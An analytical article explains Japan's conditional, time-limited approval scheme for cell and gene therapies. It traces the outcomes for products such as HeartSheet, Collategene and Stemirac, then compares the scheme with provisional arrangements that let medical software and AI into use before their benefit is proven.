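# Japan's Conditional Approval of Regenerative Therapies and Its Lessons for Deploying Unvalidated AI

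## How Japan's conditional approval works

Conditional and time-limited approval allows a company in Japan to sell a cell or gene therapy for up to seven years before proving that it works. Japan created it in a 2013 reform of its medicines law, which took effect in November 2014. The company must first show that the therapy looks acceptably safe and will probably work, then collect evidence from the patients who receive it and apply for full approval before the period ends. Eight products had entered the market this way by March 2026. Two failed to get full approval, and in late 2026 one became the first to receive it.

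Japan's scheme lets a product into use first and requires proof of benefit later. Hospitals, companies and public bodies do something similar when they adopt an unvalidated AI system, one whose benefit nobody has shown in the setting where it is used, whatever its test scores. People who design rules for AI can study how this has gone in Japan, which has more than a decade of experience with provisional deployment under written entry conditions and a fixed deadline.

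### Why cell therapies fit ordinary drug testing badly

Drug developers normally gather evidence in phases. In phase I they give the drug to a small number of people, mainly to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. In phase II they look for signs of benefit in a modest number of patients. In phase III, the confirmatory stage, they compare a larger group on the drug with a control group on a placebo or the existing treatment. They assign patients to the groups at random, so that the groups differ on average only in the treatment, and where possible keep patients and assessors from knowing who received what. They also fix in advance the endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge whether the drug works, such as survival after a year. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute they can measure sooner, such as tumour shrinkage.

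A single-arm trial, in which everyone receives the treatment, is a weaker design. Investigators may compare its results with an external control, a comparison group from outside the trial that was not randomly assigned (drawn from past patients' records, for example). This design cannot fully rule out that the treated patients were healthier to begin with or would have improved anyway.

The efficacy of living-cell therapies is hard to confirm before sale. For one heart-failure treatment, technicians grow cells from the patient's own thigh muscle into sheets, and surgeons place the sheets on the heart in an open-chest operation. Every patient receives a different batch, and few hospitals could hide from a patient whether the operation took place. *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024), from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW),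 also lists rare diseases with few patients to recruit, limited manufacturing capacity, and unfamiliar mechanisms of action as obstacles. The ministry argues that patients with life-threatening disease who do not respond to existing treatments might die if they had to wait for efficacy to be confirmed.

Variable material is an awkward reason to ask for less evidence, though. To detect a difference δ between the averages of two groups, a trial needs roughly 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ² patients in each group, where σ² is the variance of the outcome and the two z values depend on the risk of a wrong answer that the investigators accept. Differences between batches add to σ², and if they double it, the trial needs twice as many patients. In the same guidance, MHLW ties the variability of these products to the need for a trial with enough subjects. The case for early sale therefore rests on getting products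 to patients sooner. Proof is still just as necessary, and harder to get, but it comes after the product has reached patients.

### The growth policy behind the law

Conditional approval had other motives besides medical need. In 2006 researchers at Kyoto University found how to reprogramme adult cells to act like embryonic stem cells. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for this work on induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), and Sietsema (2018) traces the idea of a conditional pathway to that award. On 26 April 2013 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Regenerative Medicine Promotion Act, which directed the government to seek early approval of regenerative products while ensuring their safety.

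Within weeks, a government science council under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe drew up a strategy to create a one-trillion-yen regenerative medicine market by 2030, according to Pharma Japan's *Council Announces "Comprehensive STI Strategy" to Create One Trillion Yen Market* (2013). On 14 June, Abe presented the Japan Revitalization Strategy, a growth plan that was the third "arrow" of his economic programme, alongside monetary and fiscal policy, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *New Growth Strategy* (2013). Slides on the US National Academies website give iPS cells as the plan's example of Japanese innovation to promote.

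By March 2016, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was presenting the results to foreign companies. In its slides, *New Era of Regenerative Medicine With New Legal Framework* (2016), it spoke of making medicine "a leading industry" and forecast that Japan's regenerative market would grow from $90 million in 2012 to $10 billion in 2030. METI claimed that the time to approval had fallen from between five and eight years to three and a half, and that two new products had reached the market in less than a year, as many as in the whole period before. One of the two, a cell treatment for a complication of bone marrow transplants, had received ordinary approval, so the conditional route does not account for all of the improvement. Neither figure measures whether the products worked.

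### The three tests and the seven-year limit

Japan's main statute on medical products, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act (PMD Act), has a separate class for regenerative medical products. The class covers gene therapies, as well as human cells that a maker has cultured or otherwise processed to repair the body or treat disease. It excludes organ transplants and blood transfusions (Nagai, 2019, *Flexible and Expedited Regulatory Review Processes for Innovative Medicines*).

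Article 23-25 of the Act governs ordinary approval. According to the English text from Japanese Law Translation, a government service, the health minister may not approve a product if reviewers have not found that it has the claimed efficacy, or if they find that its harmful effects outweigh its benefits. Article 23-26 allows the minister to set aside these two grounds for refusal for a limited time. The other grounds still apply, including those concerning the maker's licence, the factory and manufacturing controls. Three tests replace the two grounds set aside.

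The product must be heterogeneous. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval* (Jokura, Yano and Yamato, 2017) points out that the statute does not define the opposite term, "homogeneous". MHLW's 2024 guidance interprets the requirement broadly, because human cells form mixed populations that change further in culture, and a gene therapy may count as heterogeneous because patients' bodies may express the gene at different levels. It is hard to think of a regenerative medical product that would fail this test, so it screens out few, if any.

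The regulators must also predict that the product has the effect its maker claims. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* (Verma and Arora, 2026) describes this standard as qualitative, because the law sets no effect size or statistical threshold and the regulators decide product by product. But MHLW wants the prediction to rest on a properly designed clinical trial, and Nagai reports that the evidence generally comes from exploratory phase I or II trials.

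The last test concerns harm. A product fails only if the regulators predict that its adverse effects are so marked, compared with its benefits, that it has no value. This is a weaker requirement than confirming safety, though officials and commentators commonly describe the scheme as "safety confirmed, efficacy predicted". Small trials could hardly support a stricter test. If ten patients receive a therapy and none has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

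Article 23-26 does not require that the disease be serious or that patients lack alternatives. Jokura and colleagues compared it with ten special routes for medical products in the United States and the European Union, each of which had at least one of these criteria: a serious disease, a small patient population, a lack of other treatments, or superiority over them. Japanese reviewers partly make up for this by weighing the severity of the disease when they judge risk against benefit, but the law does not require them to.

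Japan's conditional approval expires after a period set by the minister, up to seven years, unless the maker applies again in time. The burden of acting therefore falls on the party that wants the product to stay on sale. American accelerated approval, which dates from 1992 and usually rests on a surrogate endpoint, continues until the regulator or the company withdraws it. The European conditional authorisation lasts one year, but the authorities can renew it every year until they convert it into a standard one.

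### The procedure, step by step

MHLW handled the early approvals case by case. After finding that developers kept asking the same questions, it set out the whole procedure in *Handling of the Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2025), a notification to prefectural health departments dated 6 October 2025.

The process starts with a consultation, which the ministry recommends but does not require. Once a trial has produced usable data on efficacy and safety, the maker can consult the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews products for the ministry to approve. PMDA staff, with medical experts where necessary, advise whether the product falls within the scheme and whether the maker has a suitable plan for collecting evidence after launch. The details of that plan usually need a further meeting.

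The maker then files a "1-1 application", the same category as for any new regenerative medical product, since there is no separate application for conditional approval. The regulators decide from the file whether to attach conditions and a time limit, and the ministry tells developers not to make conditional approval their goal. The application includes a draft plan for the follow-up study, which is meant to settle during the conditional period whether the product works. PMDA checks the plan, then judges efficacy and safety on the assumption that the maker will carry it out properly. The decision therefore depends on predictions about both the company's conduct and the therapy. Finally, the minister consults the Pharmaceutical Affairs Council, an advisory body, and grants or refuses approval.

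Since the 2025 notification, a maker may in some cases apply without any trial results from Japanese patients. The main trial must have been properly conducted abroad, patients in Japan must be too few or too ill for a new trial to be practical, and the available data must suggest a benefit for Japanese patients. MHLW wants to avoid delaying therapies that other countries already have. In return, it expects a concrete plan for collecting the remaining evidence.

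Once sales begin, every patient who receives the product must in principle enter the follow-up. Enrolment continues until the ministry decides on the second application, even if the study already has all the patients it needs. Enrolling everyone makes it difficult for a company to leave out unfavourable cases, but it does not provide a comparison group. Nagai found that for the first three products, regulators required studies with external controls but did not require a randomised trial. Jokura and colleagues add that the follow-up data need to meet only the standards for post-marketing studies, which are less strict than the clinical trial standards required for ordinary approval.

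The company reports to the ministry every year, within two months of the end of each reporting period. The report includes the number of units shipped and the occurrence of defects, according to *Conditional approval for regenerative medicine products* (Kondo, Asai and Kozawa, 2026). The company must consult PMDA before it changes the follow-up plan. Doctors have a statutory duty to try to cooperate with the data collection. To sell the product for another disease, the company must file a separate first application, with its own conditions and period. Small amendments to the existing approval do not restart its period.

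Public health insurance pays for the product throughout the conditional period. Critics cited by Jokura and colleagues argue that insurers and patients therefore bear part of the cost and risk of phase III research, which the company should bear. This objection is strong as long as the follow-up is the first real test of efficacy. It would be weaker if the price reflected the lack of proof of efficacy, but Article 23-26 has no rule on price.

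The minister may extend the period by up to three years after consulting the council, and the maker must raise the matter with PMDA at least six months before the deadline. The statute allows an extension when it is especially necessary for properly examining the second application. The ministry has interpreted this broadly, giving the first product, the heart-muscle sheet HeartSheet, three extra years because its study had enrolled too few patients.

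Before the deadline, the maker must file the "1-2 application" for full approval, with the results of the follow-up. If it files in time, the conditional approval stays in force until the ministry decides, even past its expiry date. A product with a seven-year approval and the longest extension could remain on sale for ten years plus the time of the review. Japan's standard target for the review is twelve months, according to Nagai. The product can stay on sale during the review, so a company that expects a refusal has a reason to file close to the deadline.

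If the ministry grants full approval, the conditional approval ends and the company moves on to the ordinary surveillance of a new product. If the ministry refuses after the conditional period has run out, the conditional approval ends with the notice of refusal. If it refuses earlier, the conditional approval lasts until its original expiry date unless the ministry revokes it, and the council must consider whether the product still meets the efficacy and harm tests. A therapy could therefore legally stay on the market for a while after failing its second review, though after a clearly negative study it would be hard to argue that its efficacy was still predictable. The ministry also asks the company to keep collecting safety data on patients who have already received the product.

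A company may prefer to withdraw rather than face a public refusal, but withdrawing no longer prevents a published review. Under the 2025 notification, PMDA reviews the results collected before the deadline and publishes its report even if the company withdraws the application or gives up the approval. MHLW's justification is that companies owe respect to patients who accepted a product of unproven efficacy. The rule applies to withdrawals that follow a second application, so a company that let its approval lapse without filing one seems to fall outside the wording.

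### Two other schemes with similar names

Japan also has a conditional approval for ordinary drugs, introduced in October 2017. Nagai lists the original requirements: a serious disease; no standard therapy, or a clear advantage over the existing one; a confirmatory trial that would be difficult or take too long; exploratory studies that show efficacy and safety; and further surveillance or studies after launch. The approval had no expiry date. Regulators did not ask for a confirmatory comparative study of the first two drugs, both for cancer. Nagai therefore likens the scheme to the European route for "exceptional circumstances", under which the authorities accept that complete data may never arrive.

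An amendment in force since 1 May 2026 widened the drug scheme and gave the ministry the power to revoke a conditional approval. Kondo and colleagues stress that the scheme still sets no time limit on these approvals. A company must carry out the investigations and measures attached to its approval, but it never has to apply again.

A similar provision covers medical devices, and it is directly relevant to AI because the PMD Act counts computer programs as medical devices. In slides published by the international forum of device regulators (IMDRF, 2025), MHLW explained why it wanted to change the older device scheme. The law had no provision for revoking an approval, so regulators had used the scheme only where the effect was already clear or a confirmatory trial was under way, and Japan had approved fewer devices this way than the United States. The amendment permits approval based on exploratory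 trials.

The Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine, which also took effect in November 2014, governs treatment and research in hospitals and clinics outside the trials that lead to a marketing application. *Reflection on the enactment and impact of safety laws for regenerative medicine* (Takashima, Morrison and Minari, 2021) describes its origins. In 2010 a patient of a South Korean company died of a pulmonary embolism after stem cell treatment through a private clinic in Japan. Officials also worried about the number of clinics offering unproven therapies, which doctors' broad freedom to choose treatments allowed.

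Under the *Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine* (2013, Japanese Law Translation), a clinic must get a certified committee's opinion on its treatment plan and then submit the plan to the health minister. The Act sorts treatments into three classes by risk. For the riskiest class, the clinic must wait, normally for 90 days, while the minister decides whether to order changes. The Act's standards cover facilities, cell handling, safety, bioethics and compensation for injury, but they do not include proof of efficacy, and the clinic never has to file a second application. A clinic that uses an approved regenerative medical product for its approved purpose does not need a plan, because the PMD Act already covers the product.

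## What happened to the first products

Three of the eight products have reached the end of their conditional periods. HeartSheet and Collategene left the market in the summer of 2024 without full approval, and Stemirac received full approval in late 2026. The other five have from about a year and a half to a little over six years left.

The approval dates in the table come from PMDA's *List of Approved Regenerative Medical Products* (2026). Six of the eight deadlines, and the trial sizes for Stemirac, Delytact and Akuugo, come from 丸山 (2026), *再生医療等製品の市販後調査*, a set of slides on post-marketing studies by the head of the PMDA office that reviews these products. The ministry's papers give the deadlines for HeartSheet and Collategene and the trial sizes for ReHeart and Amchepry. The slides give approval dates for ReHeart and Amchepry that are a year too early, so the table counts their seven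 years from 6 March 2026, the date in PMDA's list of approved products. PMDA's list for the fiscal year that began in April, *2026年度承認品目一覧（再生医療等製品）* (2026), runs to 17 July and contains no ninth conditional approval.

| Product and use | Conditional approval | Main entry trial | Deadline | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet: muscle-cell sheets for heart failure | 18 September 2015 | 7 patients, no control group | 17 September 2023, after a three-year extension | Rejected for full approval; approval given up on 25 July 2024 |
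| Stemirac: bone marrow cells for spinal cord injury | 28 December 2018 | 13 patients, no control group | 27 December 2025 | Full approval, reported on 17 November 2026 |
| Collategene: gene therapy for leg ulcers | 26 March 2019 | 46 patients, randomised against placebo | 25 March 2024 | Application withdrawn and approval lapsed on 27 June 2024 |
| Delytact: modified virus for brain tumours | 11 June 2021 | 19 patients, no control group | 10 June 2028 | Conditional |
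| Akuugo: donor cells for paralysis after brain injury | 31 July 2024 | 61 patients, randomised against sham surgery | 30 July 2031 | Conditional |
| Elevidys: gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 13 May 2025 | International phase III trial | 12 May 2028 | Conditional |
| ReHeart: heart-muscle sheets from iPS cells | 6 March 2026 | 8 patients, no control group | 5 March 2033 | Conditional |
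| Amchepry: nerve cells from iPS cells for Parkinson's disease | 6 March 2026 | 7 patients, no control group | 5 March 2033 | Conditional |

Five of the eight products received conditional approval based on trials without a control group, which had 54 patients in total. Collategene and Akuugo had been tested in randomised, blinded trials, and Elevidys in a phase III trial. Collategene had the strongest initial evidence of the first three products but failed, while Stemirac succeeded after conditional approval based on an uncontrolled trial of 13 patients. Three finished cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the verdicts depended as much on the follow-up studies as on the initial trials.

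### HeartSheet

Terumo, a medical company in Tokyo, developed HeartSheet with Osaka University for severe heart failure caused by ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the heart muscle. The approval covered patients whom drugs and surgery had not helped enough and who had symptoms on slight exertion or at rest. Their left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out at each beat, also had to be 35 per cent or less. In a healthy heart it is more than half.

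All seven patients in the trial behind the 2015 approval received the sheets and knew they were receiving them. *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) gives the results from PMDA's review report. Twenty-six weeks after the operation, LVEF had improved in none of the patients, stayed the same in five and worsened in two. The trial had no primary endpoint for efficacy, and the investigators chose the LVEF comparison afterwards. No serious heart rhythm disturbances were reported. Terumo also had supporting data from 19 patients with related heart conditions, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* (Matsui, Israsena and colleagues, 2024).

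These figures fit a useless operation as well as they fit an effective one. Severe heart failure usually gets worse, so five stable patients out of seven might reflect a benefit. Seven patients are also too few to rule out an effect. If a third of all patients stood to improve, about one in seventeen such trials would still show no improvement in any of the seven. But without control patients, nobody could tell whether the five would have stayed stable on drugs alone.

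The regulators nevertheless predicted that HeartSheet would be effective and approved it for five years. In that time Terumo had to provide data from at least 60 patients treated in ordinary care and 120 controls from a separate clinical study of patients who had not received the sheets. Matsui and colleagues report that halfway through the period, Terumo had recruited fewer than ten patients. In November 2018, almost two years before the original deadline, the regulators agreed to extend it by three years.

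Terumo applied for full approval on 7 September 2023, ten days before the extended deadline, which kept the conditional approval in force during the review. The results appear in MHLW's *薬事審議会 再生医療等製品・生物由来技術部会 における ハートシートの審議の概要について* (2024), a summary of the expert committee meeting that considered them on 19 July 2024. Terumo had enrolled 67 treated patients, more than the 60 required, but only 49 entered the efficacy analysis, compared with 102 of the 104 controls. MHLW did not explain in the summary why the analysis left out the other 18 treated patients, more than a quarter of the group.

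The primary endpoint was the time until a patient died of heart disease, and the committee found no advantage for HeartSheet, even after statistical adjustment for differences between the two groups. The main secondary endpoints were the time until a patient was hospitalised for a major cardiovascular event, and the share of patients whose LVEF had risen by at least 5 per cent six months after the transplant. The treated patients did no better on LVEF or the other measures of heart function. The committee saw no safety problems beyond those known in 2015, but without a demonstrated benefit it no longer considered the known risks acceptable.

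The study could not show that the sheets have no effect. To compare death rates, a study needs roughly (z₁ + z₂)²/(p(1 − p)(ln h)²) deaths, where p is the share of patients who received the treatment, h is the ratio of the two death rates, and the z values again depend on the accepted risk of a wrong answer. If HeartSheet halved the rate of death from heart disease, the study, with 49 of its 151 patients treated, would need about 75 such deaths, or one for every two patients, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the sheets cut the rate by a quarter, it would need more than 400 deaths, far more than the number of patients. The calculation also assumes comparable groups, and the committee noted that the external controls limited the comparison despite the adjustment.

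So the follow-up study could have detected only a large benefit, and it did not find one. That was enough for a decision, because the law requires the company to show efficacy and Terumo had not. The full Pharmaceutical Affairs Council backed the committee on 24 July 2024. The same day, MHLW announced plans to refuse approval and told prefectural officials to have Terumo give up the conditional approval as soon as possible and make no new product in the meantime. Terumo gave it up on 25 July. HeartSheet had held its conditional approval for eight years and ten months, including ten months past the deadline.

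The committee added that its finding did not negate the 2015 judgment that the product's efficacy was predictable. This is right in a narrow sense, because Article 23-26 requires regulators to predict efficacy, and a reasonable prediction can turn out wrong. A study that ended in 2023 cannot show whether the reviewers assessed the 2015 evidence well.

Hakariya and colleagues doubt that the earlier evidence ever justified HeartSheet's conditional approval. They compared the entry trials of the first four products and found most of the decisions reasonable within the limits of the evidence. HeartSheet was the only one whose maker had reported no improvement at all. They warn that patients may receive ineffective treatments at the expense of public insurance. Their list of approved products wrongly counts Akuugo as an ordinary approval, but this does not affect the comparison. They call the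 regulators' handling of HeartSheet's second application, which was refused in 2024, scientifically fair.

The criticism of the 2015 decision is hard to answer because MHLW did not explain in its summary why results from seven patients who had not improved, with no control group, supported a prediction of efficacy. The 19 patients with related conditions may have swayed the reviewers, but they did not have the disease for which Terumo sought approval.

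Hakariya and colleagues propose stricter entry criteria and want companies to start confirmatory trials before conditional approval, as the United States has required for some drugs. They also warned that heart-muscle products made from iPS cells could follow the same course as the first products, and named the company Cuorips. MHLW has since approved Cuorips's ReHeart for the same disease, based on data from eight patients.

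### Collategene

AnGes, a Japanese gene therapy company, developed Collategene to treat blocked leg arteries. The product is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that carries the gene for hepatocyte growth factor, a protein that stimulates blood vessel growth. Doctors inject it into the leg muscle where the blood supply is poor. In March 2019, MHLW approved it for five years to treat ulcers in patients with hardened leg arteries (arteriosclerosis obliterans) or Buerger's disease, an inflammation that blocks the vessels of the limbs. The approval covered only patients who had responded poorly to drugs and were unsuited to surgery that restores blood flow.

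Unlike HeartSheet, Collategene came with a randomised, double-blind phase III trial, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was on placebo. Hakariya and colleagues report results for the 40 of 46 participants included in the main analysis. Among patients with pain at rest but no ulcers, pain eased in 8 of 16 on Collategene and 2 of 8 on placebo. If the therapy did nothing, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance in about one in four trials. Among patients with ulcers, the largest ulcer improved in all 11 on Collategene and 2 of 5 on placebo, a result that would occur by chance in only about one in 56 trials.

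The second comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on five placebo patients. If one more of them had improved, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance would have been one in twelve. Since MHLW approved Collategene for ulcers, not pain, the randomised evidence for the approved use came from only 16 people. AnGes supplemented this evidence with an uncontrolled open-label trial in Buerger's disease, in which ulcers improved in 6 of 9 patients, and with seven further trials, some from abroad.

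AnGes then had to run a follow-up study with external controls, as the makers of the other two early products did. Patients and doctors knew who was receiving the therapy. According to MHLW, AnGes applied for full approval on 31 May 2023, nearly ten months before the conditional approval was due to expire on 25 March 2024. The conditional approval therefore stayed in force past that date while PMDA reviewed the data. On 27 June 2024 AnGes withdrew the application, and the approval lapsed. The same day, MHLW asked hospitals to stop using the product even before it came off the insurance price list, because the stock in circulation was due for recall.

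The result became public despite the withdrawal. PMDA had already written its review report, and the expert committee discussed it on 19 July, at the same meeting that considered HeartSheet. According to MHLW's *薬事審議会 再生医療等製品・生物由来技術部会 における コラテジェン筋注用４ｍｇについて（概要）* (2024), a one-page account of that discussion, the open-label follow-up did not reproduce the results of the double-blind phase III trial. The ministry made such publication the general rule in 2025.

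Unblinded studies usually make a new treatment look better than it is, because hopeful patients and doctors tend to see improvement. A disappointing result from such a study is therefore stronger evidence against Collategene. The comparison may have been unfair, though, for instance if the control patients had milder disease. Still, the most likely weakness is in the entry trial itself, which compared 11 patients with 5. Companies bring forward products whose early trials went well, and in a small trial some of that success is luck. The measured benefit will often shrink when more patients receive the therapy, even if nobody made a mistake.

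The committee said that Collategene's outcome did not negate the original prediction of efficacy, as it had said of HeartSheet. The statement is easier to accept for Collategene because the reviewers in 2019 had some grounds for a prediction, though weak ones, from a blinded trial in which treated patients did clearly better than controls. Since the committee used almost the same words for both products, the wording probably reflects the low legal standard for a prediction more than any fresh assessment of the early evidence.

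AnGes planned to apply for approval again with new data, according to Pharma Japan's *AnGes Alters Strategy for Collategene, Halts Japan Sales for Fresh Submission*. Mitsubishi Tanabe Pharma, which had sold Collategene in Japan, left the partnership in August 2024.

### Stemirac

Spinal cord injury leaves about 5,000 people in Japan with lasting damage every year. Surgeons can relieve pressure on the cord and stabilise the spine, but lost function often does not return, even after rehabilitation. Stemirac is meant to limit the secondary damage, which continues for months after the injury. Researchers at Sapporo Medical University developed it, and Nipro, a medical products company, brought it to market.

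Doctors aim to take 20 to 50 millilitres of the patient's bone marrow within 31 days of the injury, along with about a litre of blood in several sessions. Nipro's technicians isolate mesenchymal stem cells, which can form several tissues, from the marrow and multiply them in a medium that contains the patient's own serum. The patient receives 50 million to 200 million of these cells through an intravenous drip. According to PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2018), the cells are thought to gather at the injury, release nerve-protecting substances, dampen inflammation and partly turn into nerve cells.

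The entry trial took place at a single hospital and had no control group. Seventeen patients enrolled, and the investigators analysed 13. They graded each patient on the American Spinal Injury Association's impairment scale shortly before the infusion and again 220 days after the injury. Grade A means no feeling or movement in the lowest segments of the cord, B some feeling but no movement, C weak movement, D more useful strength, and E normal function.

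Twelve of the 13 patients had gained at least one grade. They were five of the six who started at grade A, both who started at grade B, and all five who started at grade C, according to *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026), a news report based on ministry papers.

Critics of the approval objected that many of these patients might have improved anyway. People often regain some function in the first months after a spinal cord injury, especially if they still have some feeling or movement below it, as seven of the 13 did. Matsui and colleagues report that *Nature* ran a series of news articles and editorials strongly criticising the wider Japanese approach.

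The strength of the trial's evidence depends on the rate of natural recovery, which the trial could not measure. If half of such patients would gain a grade without the cells, a result at least as good as 12 out of 13 would occur by chance in about one in 600 trials. If three quarters would, it would occur in about one in eight. The improvement in five of the six grade A patients is harder to attribute to natural recovery, because complete injuries recover less often, but six patients is a very small sample.

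PMDA had conceded part of this objection in advance. Its reviewers concluded in 2018 only that the therapy was "expected to have a certain level of efficacy" and that its safety was acceptable. They wrote that the data were limited and that the company must verify efficacy after launch. They also pointed to the poor results of existing treatment. This is a defence of gathering further evidence after approval. It does not dispute what the critics said about the trial, and its strength depends on the quality of the follow-up study.

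MHLW approved Stemirac on 28 December 2018, six months after Nipro applied, and set the full seven years. For the efficacy verdict, 丸山 lists two comparisons, both limited to patients aged 20 to 70 with injuries in the neck part of the cord:

- **Grade A:** 27 treated patients against 54 external controls. The endpoint was the share who improved by two grades or more.
- **Grades B and C:** 63 treated patients against 125 external controls. The endpoint was the share who improved by one grade or more.

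Both comparisons measured recovery from six to eight weeks after the injury until day 180. This design addresses some of the early criticism. Part of the natural recovery happens before six weeks, so it no longer counts towards the result. The investigators also required a larger gain from grade A patients than the entry trial had, and Nipro now had a comparison group. But the controls were still external, so a difference in surgery, rehabilitation or motivation between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of the cells.

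The two comparisons could reliably detect only a large benefit. If one in ten control patients with grade A injuries gained two grades, a study of 27 against 54 patients would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit only if about four in ten treated patients gained two grades. In the other cohort, if half of the controls gained a grade, about seven in ten treated patients would have to gain one for the same chance of detection. These recovery rates are illustrative, but the entry trial had suggested effects at least this large, so the studies were not hopelessly small to test them.

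Nipro filed for full approval of Stemirac on 14 November 2025, six weeks before the deadline, after concluding from its own analysis that the follow-up had confirmed efficacy and safety. It announced the filing three days later, according to Pharma Japan's *Nipro Files for Full Approval of Stemirac Cell Therapy* (2025). The expert committee endorsed full approval on 15 October 2026. The meeting was closed to the public because, the ministry said, an open one could reveal companies' intellectual property.

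The health minister, Kenichiro Ueno, announced the decision the next day, describing it as the first of its kind under the scheme. He called Stemirac groundbreaking and mentioned patients who had become able to walk after receiving it alongside rehabilitation. Such cases show that patients can recover after the treatment, but they cannot separate the effect of the cells from that of the rehabilitation. On 17 November 2026 Pharma Japan reported that Stemirac had gained full approval.

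The figures behind the decision were not public when the committee gave its endorsement. As of 18 October, 春夏冬 had found neither the results nor the committee's papers on the websites of the ministry and Nipro, and expected them to appear in the review report after formal approval. That report had apparently not been published by early December. Outsiders therefore know how Nipro designed the comparisons and that the regulators accepted the outcome, but not how large the benefit was, whether both cohorts met their endpoints, or how closely the controls resembled the treated patients.

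This gap matters more for a success than for a failure. The committee that judged HeartSheet warned that external controls limited the comparison, but a comparison that shows no benefit leaves the maker without proof even if it is unreliable. For Stemirac, the same general type of comparison has to support a claim of benefit. Stemirac's conditional approval also covered all traumatic spinal cord injuries of grades A to C, while the two comparisons covered only neck injuries in patients aged 20 to 70. Until the review report is available, Stemirac is good evidence that a company can finish a follow-up study on time under this scheme, but weaker evidence that the treatment works.

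### Delytact

Delytact, from the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, is a herpes virus altered to multiply in tumour cells and destroy them. Surgeons inject it into malignant gliomas, a group of aggressive brain tumours. The trial that supported its conditional approval took place at one hospital and had no control group. An independent committee recommended stopping the trial early for efficacy, after 12 of the first 13 patients followed for a year had survived that long.

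Delytact's conditional approval runs until 10 June 2028, and the follow-up was still under way in March 2026. Daiichi Sankyo is to compare the survival of all treated patients with that of people diagnosed at the same hospitals between two and two and a half years before the first patient there received Delytact. The two groups are to be matched on ten factors. The company aims to include 150 patients with newly diagnosed glioblastoma (the most common and deadliest of these tumours), 100 whose glioblastoma has returned, and 60 to 100 with malignant glioma.

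## Where AI is already used on a promise of later evidence

Public bodies in Germany, England, Japan and the United States already allow medical use of software, some of it AI, before its makers have shown that it helps patients. AI developers do something similar on their own authority when they give a new model to a few customers before opening it to everyone. The table compares these arrangements with Japan's scheme for regenerative medical products.

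| Regime | Entry test | Evidence owed | Deadline | Who pays | Default at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: regenerative medical products | Acceptable safety and predicted efficacy, usually from a small trial | Follow-up study of treated patients | Up to 7 years, plus up to 3 | Public health insurance | Approval ends unless the maker has applied for full approval |
| Germany: provisional listing of health apps | Lower-risk device, plausible benefit, study plan | Comparative study that shows a benefit | 12 months, up to 24 | Statutory health insurers | The regulator removes the app |
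| England: NICE early-use guidance | Could meet an unmet need, and safe enough to use meanwhile | Data on the gaps that NICE lists | 2 years for AI fracture tools | NHS bodies that choose to buy | NICE reviews the evidence and may withdraw its guidance |
| Japan: two-stage software approval | Enough evidence for a narrow claim | Clinical evidence for the full claim | No standard period | Patients, for the software itself | The narrow approval stays |
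| United States: TEMPO pilot | The FDA selects the device makers | Reports on performance in use | No common date at launch | Medicare, through care organisations | The FDA can enforce its rules again |
| Utah: regulatory sandbox | Agreement with the state's AI office | Reports to the state | 12 months, renewable | Patients, in the prescription pilot | The exemption from state rules ends |
| Staged access by AI developers | The developer's own tests | None owed to outsiders | None | The developer and its customers | The developer decides |

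Only the German and English schemes share the central feature of Japan's conditional approval of regenerative therapies, a deadline for the maker to provide evidence of benefit. Japan's two-stage software approval also calls for this evidence but has no common deadline. Utah's agreements have an end date, but companies do not have to prove any benefit by then. TEMPO participants must report how their devices perform, while a developer that gives access in stages does not have to report anything to outsiders.

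Monitoring can show that a product harms people if the harm is frequent or unusual enough to notice. It seldom shows whether a product helps, because it provides no comparison group. A company can therefore fulfill a monitoring duty for years without finding out whether its product helps. The EU's AI Act will require this kind of monitoring for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply.

### Germany's apps on prescription

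Since 2020, German doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe apps and browser programs that help patients detect, monitor, treat or relieve an illness. These are called DiGA, the German abbreviation for "digital health applications". About 73 million people with statutory health insurance are entitled to them, according to BfArM, the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices. Patients with a suitable diagnosis can also ask their insurer for an app directly.

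Most DiGA are not AI. They lead patients with conditions such as insomnia or back pain through lessons, exercises and diaries that the maker has prepared in advance. The scheme is still the closest tested parallel for AI, because it covers software and has produced about 50 verdicts, compared with three in Japan.

BfArM has three months to assess an app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and "positive healthcare effect", which can be a medical benefit or an improvement in care that matters to patients. A maker that can already prove the effect gets a permanent listing. A maker without proof can apply for a provisional listing if it makes a plausible case for the benefit and submits a study plan from an independent institution. The maker then has 12 months to prove the effect, or 24 at most.

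Germany's provisional listing is open only to devices in the lower risk classes. Makers of class IIb devices, the next class up, must prove a benefit before listing. European device rules put software in class IIb or higher if its errors could seriously harm a patient, so the provisional route excludes much of the medical AI that people worry about. Japan has no such risk limit, and its first conditional approval went to a product that requires open-chest surgery.

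#### How many apps passed

The fullest record comes from GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of the statutory insurers, which reports to the German parliament every year. Between September 2020 and the end of 2025, BfArM listed 74 apps. Fourteen had proof of benefit when listed, and 60 entered provisionally. Of those 60, 34 had become permanent, 16 had left the directory without proof, and 10 were still provisional. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a business news item that draws on BfArM, the directory held 62 apps by October 2026, 50 of them permanent. That leaves 12 provisional.

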